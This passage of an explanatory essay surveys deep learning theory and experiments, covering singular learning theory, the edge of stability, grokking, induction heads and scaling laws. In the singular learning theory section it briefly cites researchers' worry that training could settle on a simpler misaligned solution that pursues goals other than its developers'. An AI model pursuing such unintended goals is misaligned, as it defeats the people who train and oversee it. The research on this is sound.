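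If the hypothesis is true, there is reason to expect some laws to survive a jump that comes with scale, since a law of the infinite network should become more accurate as models grow. Some recent mathematics supports the hypothesis. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It shows that as such a network gets deeper, its training approaches that of a network with infinite width and depth, even if each layer has only one hidden unit. For L layers of M hidden units, part of the error shrinks like 1/L and the rest like 1/√(ML), so 100 layers of 100 units have an effective width of 10,000. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves for the linear case that taking width to infinity before depth gives the same result as the reverse order.

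The right limit is less clear for depth. Theorists can divide each layer's correction by the depth or by the square root of the depth, and transformers trained in these two ways approach different solutions as depth grows. Nobody yet knows which limit matters more. The dataset also has to grow with the network, because an infinitely large model can fit a fixed dataset perfectly and doesn't show the gradual improvement with size seen in real models.

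According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. This is testable but hard to establish. If a narrow network generalised better than a wide one, a defender could reply that constraining the wide network in some other way would work as well, and the critic would have to rule out every such alternative. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) argues that theorists undervalue finite-width effects when they treat them only as errors, and proposes describing a finite network as an interacting system in its own right. This different reading of the mathematics would count against the hypothesis only if it led to a general benefit that only finite size could provide.

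### Quantities that training leaves unchanged

The solvable network also has a conservation law. In the equations for a and b, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so their difference, a² − b², stays constant through every plateau and jump.

The cause is a symmetry, in that doubling a and halving b leaves the product ab unchanged. Noether's theorem, which physicists use to derive the conservation of energy and momentum, links each continuous symmetry of this kind to a conserved quantity. Many nonlinear networks have similar symmetries. For instance, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the output. If the unit has no other adjustable parameters, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. Attention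 layers also have conserved quantities.

Real training takes steps of finite size, which break the law slightly. In the two-weight example, one step at learning rate η multiplies the conserved quantity, a² − b², by 1 − η²(s − ab)². With η = 0.01 and an error (s − ab) of 1, the quantity shrinks by one part in 10,000 in that step.

A law like this could in principle survive even a change of training method, because its derivation depends on the symmetry, not on the data or the particular loss. It would still hold if a reward replaced next-token prediction, as long as the reward depended only on the network's outputs and training still followed the gradient in small steps. Common practice violates these conditions, because developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately.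 We can also learn little from the law about what a network can do, since a² − b² keeps the same value throughout training.

### Singular learning theory

Symmetries also mean that many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe how they learn. The theory measures how much room there is around a solution. If V is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

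V ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. For one weight w and a loss of w², λ is 1/2, and a tolerance of 0.0001 allows w to stray 0.01 either way. For a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same tolerance allows 0.1. A lower λ means a roomier and, in this sense, simpler solution. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, while in a singular one it is lower.

The theory applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrives. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain the central result. After n examples, most of the probability lies around the solution with the lowest

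nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss per example. Accuracy counts in proportion to n and simplicity only in proportion to log n, so a simple but less accurate solution can lead at first and lose later.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 50 higher. At 10,000 examples, its accuracy advantage is 100 and its complexity penalty is 460, so the simpler solution is strongly favoured. The two are equally favoured when 0.01n = 50 ln n, at about 54,500 examples. The odds favour the simpler solution by about e⁴¹ to 1 at 50,000 examples and the more accurate one by about e⁵⁰ to 1 at 60,000, so a smooth formula again produces a jump. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a case in which the simpler solution is misaligned (it pursues something other than what its developers wanted) and the more accurate one is aligned. With too little data, learning could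 settle on the misaligned solution even though the aligned one fits the data better.

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) treats the theory's Bayesian learner as an idealisation that yields predictions for researchers to check on real networks. For grokking, the theory has a further gap, which Lavie and colleagues' result shares. Because n measures the amount of data, not the time within a run, the formula can rank the solutions but can't predict when the network will move from one to the other.

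Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, keep those two questions apart. They studied small networks that learn addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. For a typical solution with K hidden units, if K is not too large, they derived

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Such a network has 3pK weights, so λ is slightly less than half that number. The difference is 1/2 for each hidden unit, because the unit's weights can be rescaled in the right proportion without changing the network's output. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ. Estimates of λ made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation, so λ is useful for monitoring a transition under way. They did not use it to forecast when the transition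 would come.

A more direct attempt to predict when transitions happen gave a weak result. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, borrowed a formula from chemistry in which the wait before a transition depends exponentially on the change in nL + λ log n. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their waiting times followed the expected trend, but the formula explained little of the variation. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several transitions, even the direction of the trend depended on how the analysis detected a transition.

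Lakkapragada also compared measured values of λ with theory. For linear networks with 100 inputs and a bottleneck of r units, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The measurements fitted 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the same form but coefficients about 13% too small. For polynomials, λ was below the expected value of half the degree, possibly because the inputs covered only a limited range. In a side experiment, a wide network that memorised had a lower λ than a different kind of model that generalised, so comparisons of λ between architectures need care.

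Supporters and critics who accept the mathematics still disagree about how widely it applies. The formula leaves out smaller terms that stop mattering as n grows. In the comments under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, a defender of the theory argued that such approximations work well throughout applied mathematics, and that experiments must show where they hold because theory alone can't. A critic replied that theoretical reasoning can help settle this too, and guessed that very large networks begin to generalise correctly while the omitted terms still outweigh the ones the theory keeps. Most of the experiments so far have used small networks, where researchers can repeat a run hundreds of times.

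### Chan's criticism and change of mind

A few days before his essay, Chan had assessed the case for learning mechanics in *Quick Paper Review* and found it unconvincing. He thought the field had so far mainly explained facts that experimenters already knew. Its one notable practical success was a set of rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow, and he argued that people could have found those by experiment or with a simple toy model. Engineers had told him that the academic theories did not help them with large language models. He also considered the programme too narrow to be a theory of deep learning, because its researchers don't try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so their work can't be used to audit that network.

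Simon and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms. They expect a full account of language models to take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are already useful, for example in designing optimisers. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of networks' internal mechanisms to biology and the study of their behaviour to psychology, and expect to need all three. This is a fair answer to the charge of narrowness, provided nobody expects learning mechanics alone to show whether a model is safe. It does less to answer the charge of retrodiction, because a theory built to explain known plateaus and loss curves hasn't yet been tested on a new case.

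In the discussion under another of Chan's essays, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob defended theory by comparing it to physics before the Second World War. Physicists then had idealised models, a good account of the hydrogen atom and some useful limits, but could explain only a small part of what happens in the Sun. Vaintrob argued that this did not mean they were on the wrong track, because a theory explains only fragments until enough of its parts are in place. Chan replied that the physicists had achieved much more, since by the 1930s they knew what the Sun was made of and where its energy came from. He saw only rudimentary equivalents in deep learning, where nobody can yet explain in similar detail how gradient descent produces capable systems.

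Chan did change his mind about part of the field. In *Maybe I was too harsh*, he wrote that he had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the lazy regime, which he rightly considered a poor description of how real networks learn. He then read further and found that studies of how signals pass through random networks, and of the rich limit of shallow networks, had led to Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a framework that covers deep networks in both the lazy and rich regimes. The framework predicts how to set hyperparameters so that values tuned on a small model still work on a larger one. Chan had thought of this as one brilliant person's achievement, but he now saw a tradition that had built on its own results and made falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. Because those predictions concern larger models than the ones used for tuning, they are also the best answer to his complaint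 about retrodiction. He still thought it far from established that theory could explain why networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

### Is the missing theory one of data?

A commenter on Chan's review, by contrast, argued that theorists now understand the learning process fairly well, so if they still can't explain the most advanced language models, the important complexity probably lies in the data. Hoogland also argues for putting data first, because the same architecture produces completely different models when trained on different datasets, and different architectures often form similar representations when trained on the same data.

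An experiment from 2016 supports part of this view. As Chan recounts in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned these labels almost perfectly, and on a dataset of small images, this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true ones. But only training on the true labels led to correct answers on new pictures. Since the networks and training procedure were the same in both cases, an explanation of generalisation must take the data into account.

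In reply to the commenter, Chan questioned why another decade of sophisticated but little-used theory should count as new evidence if the same experiment had already shown in 2016 that data matters. He added that simple toy models had produced more practical tools than the elaborate mathematics, and that the failure of one kind of theory is no reason to expect another kind to be useful. He also argued that data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it.

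In a deep linear network, the equation for u comes from the learning process, but the strengths s come from the data, and the equation can't predict when any jump will happen without them. Researchers can calculate s in advance for a small artificial dataset. Nobody has an equivalent list for internet text, which is one reason theorists can't yet derive scaling-law exponents for realistic models. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the patterns available to learn change as the model improves.

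## Laboratory experiments: regularities and sudden changes in training

Experimenters can study networks that are too complicated to solve mathematically, and can change one setting at a time to see its effect. They have found regularities such as the edge of stability and neural collapse. They have also observed two sudden changes in detail, grokking and the formation of induction heads. In both cases, they can test whether any regularity holds through the change and whether any earlier measurement predicts when it will happen.

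### The edge of stability

In full-batch training, sharpness tends to settle near 2 divided by the learning rate. The number comes from the simplest possible loss, a bowl with one weight x and curvature a:

L = ½ax²

The slope at x is ax, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηa)x. If η is 0.01 and the curvature a is 190, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.9. The weight jumps from one side of the bowl to the other but lands a little lower each time, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of the original distance is left. If the curvature is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold. The distance shrinks only if the curvature is below 200, which is 2/η. With many weights, the bowl curves differently in different directions, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable.

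Textbook analyses of gradient descent therefore assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, showed that in real networks it usually rises to that threshold and stays there. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The sharpness climbed almost from the start, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. When it reached 200, the value of 2/η at their learning rate of 0.01, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further with each step, as they would in a quadratic bowl. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. On a true quadratic the loss would have kept growing, but here it began to fall again, unevenly, while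 the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200.

The same thing happened in eleven networks with two loss formulas, in a transformer trained on a small language dataset, in a deep linear network and in three standard image networks. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and continued until it reached the new threshold. Standard momentum, which carries a share β of each step over into the next, raises the threshold for a quadratic to (2 + 2β)/η. In runs with momentum, the sharpness settled at this higher value.

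Staying below the threshold is possible but very slow. In one image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were vanishingly small. To keep this network stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a rate of 0.16.

The regularity has exceptions even in full-batch training. With cross-entropy, the loss formula used to train language models, sharpness usually drops near the end of a run. Sharpness also rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so it may never reach the threshold if the learning rate is low enough.

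In many of these networks, an experimenter can forecast when the swings will begin. Until the sharpness reaches its threshold, runs at different learning rates follow the same path at different speeds, so 100 steps at 0.01 lead to about the same weights as 50 steps at 0.02. One slow run is therefore enough to predict when every faster run will become unstable. The method failed for the transformer and the deep linear network, whose runs left the common path before the sharpness reached its threshold. Cohen and colleagues credit Stanisław Jastrzębski's group with having in effect conjectured the effect itself in 2020, based on experiments with small batches.

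### Why training does not blow up

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of a real loss changes from place to place. Alex Damian and colleagues found that this difference is what rescues training. Suppose the weights are a distance x from a central point, along the steepest direction u. To the next order of approximation, the gradient there is

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S points in the direction in which it grows fastest. As the weights swing from side to side, x changes sign, so the middle term roughly cancels over time. The last term doesn't cancel, because x² is never negative. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and wider swings push harder. Eventually the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings die down, and progressive sharpening takes over again. Damian's group call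 this self-stabilisation.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, published at a 2025 conference, simplified the problem by averaging the swings away. When only one direction is unstable, the smoothed path, or central flow, obeys

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here t counts steps, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. σ² doesn't need to be fitted to the data, because only one value keeps the sharpness at 2/η. The equation closely predicted the long-run course of training in several practical architectures. A version for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, also worked. The loss along the smoothed path falls steadily even while the measured loss jumps about, so progress is easier to see along the smoothed path.

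This is a strong result for a theory of real networks, but its derivation is informal, it covers only full-batch training, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold from the relation between successive steps of gradient descent, so the threshold is well supported. Researchers know less about why sharpness rises to it. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for the increase.

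### Small batches, Adam and language models

The 2021 experiments showed that with the small batches developers use in practice, the sharpness does not settle at a value one could calculate from the settings. Each batch has a slightly different curvature, and this variation can make training unstable. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a stochastic edge of stability, at which reducing the batch size is enough to make the local quadratic approximation diverge. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano found a different quantity, based on the curvature of individual batches, that does hover around 2/η. Most of their experiments used small image networks.

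Adam needs another adjustment. It rescales the step for each weight, so the curvature has to be rescaled in the same way before the comparison. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for this rescaled sharpness as

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ sets the amount of momentum. At the common setting of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can meanwhile keep rising.

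Each of these repairs changes what researchers measure, so they may be redefining the law to exclude its failures. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, partly address this concern with a single definition that covers small batches and adaptive optimisers and reduces to the original 2/η rule for full-batch gradient descent. They stop a training run at a checkpoint, replace the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulate further training at several learning rates. If the simulation stays bounded just below the actual learning rate but diverges just above it, training is at the edge of stability. They must first correct for directions in which the loss curves downwards, because the simulation would diverge along them at any learning rate, although real training remains stable.

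The test covered more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs, with models of 43 to 787 million parameters. Many checkpoints were at the edge, but the effect disappeared when the batch was too small or when the learning rate became low enough, as it often does late in a run. Across the five datasets compared, the edge tended to appear at a larger batch size where training could also use larger batches without a worse final loss. At a very high learning rate of 0.04, training went well past the edge and ended with a higher loss.

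The original law is therefore exact within a narrow domain. Its broader form describes a common regime of language-model pretraining that developers can enter or leave by changing two settings. Cai and colleagues mostly used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and left open what happens with Muon, a newer optimiser. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines this question in models of up to a billion parameters.

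### Neural collapse

In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported a regularity in the late training of image classifiers. They kept training the networks after these had stopped making errors on the training pictures, and examined the last layer before the output. The activations for all pictures of a class drew together around a single point, while the points for different classes moved as far apart as possible, at equal angles. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. They found this pattern, called neural collapse, in three families of networks on seven standard image datasets. The networks approach the pattern gradually, so there is no jump whose timing needs to be predicted.

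In these experiments, each class had about the same number of training pictures. When the numbers are very unequal, the points for rare classes can merge. The collapse is also weaker on pictures the network hasn't seen. In language models, the exact pattern is usually impossible. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 directions at equal angles of this kind, and a small GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions for 50,257 possible tokens. Such a model also cannot reach zero error on ordinary text, because the same opening words can continue in different ways.

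### Inside a network that groks

Grokking looks much less orderly from outside the network. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They found that the network needed more and more steps to generalise as the training set shrank, but they had no way to see what was happening inside it during the delay. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a way in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Steinhardt was a co-author, and Chan is the Lawrence Chan who later criticised deep learning theory.

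In one experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, and soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs came close to 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles, and gives every possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

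cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number, the frequency. The term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With any single frequency, though, some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore added up five frequencies, and only the right answer gets the full score from all of them. To check this account, the group removed parts of the output. The loss rose significantly when they took out any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they took out everything else.

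They then reanalysed the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it shows how well the circular method works alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies, so it shows how well the network does on its training examples without that method. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the circular method, although its ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The test loss dropped suddenly only after the circular method had been built, between 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

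So a regularity continued through the change, but it would have been hard to use as a warning. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they could calculate these two measures only after training. They also acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting when the jump will happen. The measures don't transfer easily to other tasks either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one indicator tracked grokking well for modular addition, but multiplication needed a different one.

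### Predicting and removing the delay

More recent work has made some progress on prediction. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. Extrapolated measurements of the two speeds implied that the range of model sizes that grok consistently would shrink as the modulus grew. The range did shrink, and at moduli of 193, 197 and 199 no sampled size showed a delay in all ten runs. This forecast went beyond the fitted data, but it concerns which networks will grok, not when they will. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses the length of the delay, which singular learning theory does not give. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) solves a simplified model in which the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions, such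 as weight decay) and the amount of data per dimension. Even when that model has nearly learned the right pattern, leftover fitting of irrelevant features can keep its test accuracy low.

The delay before generalisation is easier to remove than to predict. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, less weight decay made the delay longer, and networks trained without regularisation never generalised. With enough training data, the losses on training and unseen examples fell together. The simplified model in *Statistical Vignettes*, however, can grok without weight decay.

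Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed a simple explanation of these effects. As the overall size of the weights increases, the training loss falls and stays low, forming an L, while the test loss forms a U and is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data almost at once, then take a long time to drift into the range where it generalises. Guided by this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-like tasks where it was best known.

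Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, saw it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves. They also induced it by adding dimensions of irrelevant information to the data. They suggest that it may occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity. If so, the candidate law is about how error and complexity compete during that search, and the long plateau is how this competition appears under one set of conditions.

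### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Whether large models grok during pretraining depends partly on how grokking is defined. In the original experiments, a network saw the same examples thousands of times, and the test set came from the same clean source. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that a language model sees most of its data about once, that the text comes from many overlapping sources, and that people then use the model for very different tasks. One training accuracy curve and one test accuracy curve no longer capture what is happening.

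The delay in learning grammar that Muckatira and colleagues found in pretraining is the closest match so far, because they could separate phrases the model had been trained on from those it hadn't. They also compared the model's internal activations before and after its grammar improved. Afterward, the directions that represent grammatical correctness separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better, and they occupied more dimensions. These changes accompanied the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they would have predicted it.

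Averaging may hide other sudden changes. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for making training the central subject of a science of AI, cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues. The overall loss curve in that work was smooth, and abrupt breakthroughs in particular skills appeared only when the loss was broken down by type of example. So the evidence supports delayed learning of some skills in language models of modest size, but not a sudden move by a whole model from memorisation to understanding.

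### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which copy tokens from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. An attention head in an earlier layer first attaches to each token information about the one before it. The induction head uses this information to find a token that previously followed A and copy it.

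Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference started below 0.15, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. During the same period of training, induction heads formed and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

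After the change, for example, a model was much better at completing the name "Dursleys" on the first page of *Harry Potter*, where it occurs several times. But it became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error is good evidence of the mechanism, since a general improvement in language ability would not explain it.

Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. One-layer models can't normally form induction heads, and they never acquired much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could directly compare the current token with the token before each earlier one. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The researchers also disabled induction heads in small attention-only models,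 which removed nearly all in-context learning. They had no such tests for their largest models and only 15 snapshots of training, so the evidence there is a correlation.

Some networks learn in context early in training and later lose the ability, as Biderman and colleagues recount. Kayo Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that once language models have memorised a task in their weights, they rely less on induction heads to perform it. It is therefore safer to claim that these heads form during training than that they account for most in-context learning in a finished model.

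### When induction heads form

Here researchers have a formula that uses only settings known before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences in a batch, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

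updates of the weights. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues saw is therefore probably not a constant of nature, but a product of how they set up their training runs.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy because Aoyama and colleagues fitted its constants to the same runs. Both counts also include the factor B × C, which varied several thousandfold, so they would be correlated even if the formula were mediocre. Still, the fit held when the group repeated six of the configurations with different random starts. A good next test would be to fix the constants and predict the timing in a much larger model.

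Training data can prevent the change altogether. Aoyama's group trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it each time. When the same continuation followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. Induction heads also failed to form in models trained on natural text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

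The source of the text also seems to affect timing, and the formula has no term for it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters. The induction circuit reached its full size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages, and after about 6 billion in a model trained on the Pile, an older mixture of sources. These figures show when the circuit finished forming, while Aoyama's formula predicts when it starts, so they don't directly contradict the formula. A second change, in which attention heads start to direct much of their attention to the first token, reached its halfway point only after 264 billion tokens in one of the DCLM models and 419 billion in the other. This second change was sharp in only one of the three models.

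Nothing special seems to happen in the data just before the induction heads appear. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed to the heads and found useful ones spread evenly over the run. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical window. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities and found that three of them were enough to reproduce the sudden drop in loss. This resembles the plateau and jump of the deep linear network.

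A warning sign measured during training has been harder to find. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. The paper's measure of how strongly repeated passages influence one another jumped, but only shortly after the induction heads had started to form.

### From the laboratory to larger systems

Laboratory experiments can establish causes. In one experiment that Biderman and colleagues describe, researchers had noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. They changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it brings on the improvement, which they could not have done by observing finished models. Being able to repeat training runs with little compute is almost as valuable, because near the point where an ability appears,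 runs that differ only in their random starting weights can fall into separate groups that generalise in different ways.

The main weakness of these experiments is that their results may not extend to larger models or other kinds of training. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a single layer performing one arithmetic task, and Cai and colleagues' largest model had fewer than a billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also differs in kind from the training in these experiments. The edge of stability, for example, describes movement over a fixed loss surface. When a model learns from its own outputs, that surface shifts as the model changes, so a result from pretraining may not apply to reinforcement learning.

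Biderman and colleagues think theories of training are worth having even though they may be approximate and limited to particular domains. They object to the habit of correcting a model's behaviour after training without asking how it arose. They propose three signs of progress, from easiest to hardest: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. They answer the objection that engineering succeeds without theory by arguing that success at one scale then gives little guidance about the next. They also respond to people who say that safety can't wait, agreeing that quick fixes are often necessary but arguing that they keep failing in similar ways.

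Biderman and colleagues' best example of the method concerns memorisation. Before running the experiment, they predicted that a language model would be more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first results showed no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one that held across models. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise from a dataset in a fixed order is harder, and remains an open problem. Partly trained versions of the large model gave better forecasts than fully trained smaller models, but neither was good enough. According to Biderman and colleagues, forecasts from small models have become routine only for pretraining loss.

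## Observation across scale: does loss follow a law?

Forecasts of pretraining loss rely on "the scaling law", a name that covers three separate claims. The first is that loss falls towards a floor as a power law when developers add parameters, data or compute but keep the same recipe (the architecture, the kind of data, the training method and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens). The second is that the constants in this formula keep their values when the recipe changes. The third is that the loss of the best models falls at a steady rate from year to year. A new recipe could change the constants and break the yearly trend while leaving the formula intact, so evidence for one claim may not support the others.

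### From Hestness to Hoffmann

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how neural networks' error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The error followed a power law in all four fields, though the exponents differed. Better models lowered the whole curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of transformer language models fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network made little difference. The exponent for compute was 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-3 family extended the range of compute by two orders of magnitude and its loss stayed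 close to the published curve, so the curve successfully predicted loss beyond the fitted data. The loss also had no visible kink between 100 and 400 million parameters, where translation ability jumped, although these sizes lie inside the range that Kaplan's team had already fitted.

Developers also used the curves to plan training runs. Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed amount of compute C forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team advised making N proportional to C^0.73 and D to C^0.27. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.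 To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

### The formula, worked through for Chinchilla

Hoffmann's team summarised its runs with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by a finite model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

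For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 about 2,520. The penalties are therefore 406.4/4,870 = 0.083 and 410.7/2,520 = 0.163, and the loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

This loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. For Gopher, the penalties are 0.052 for model size and 0.251 for limited data, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Gopher's shortage of data raised its loss by more than its size lowered it.

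The formula also implies a best size for any amount of compute. Minimising L with 6ND held fixed gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The published exponents give β/(α+β) = 0.28/0.62, or 0.45. Two other methods used by Hoffmann's team gave values closer to 0.5, and this mismatch later turned out to be a sign of an error.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's advice in 2024, then removed the disagreement by correcting three things. Kaplan's team had left the network's last layer out of the compute count, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each size. Porian's team found that it was not essential to match the learning rate's decay schedule to the length of each run, although Hoffmann's team had blamed the disagreement on Kaplan's failure to do so.

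Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced most of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann using transformers with only two layers. The results depended on whether N included the embedding parameters, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers. With these weights included, the best model size and amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann had found. Without them, the exponents were 0.74 for model size, very close to Kaplan's 0.73, and 0.39 for data, well above his 0.27.

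An example shows why the choice has such a large effect. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a two-layer transformer of width 64 has about 3.2 million embedding parameters and only 0.1 million others. At width 2,048 it has about 100 million of each. Between these two sizes the full count grows about 60-fold and the count without embeddings about 1,000-fold, so the slope of a loss curve depends on which count is used. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once a law specifies which parameters N includes. The disagreement still had practical consequences, because for two years developers had reason to build models that were too large for their data.

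### Errors in the constants

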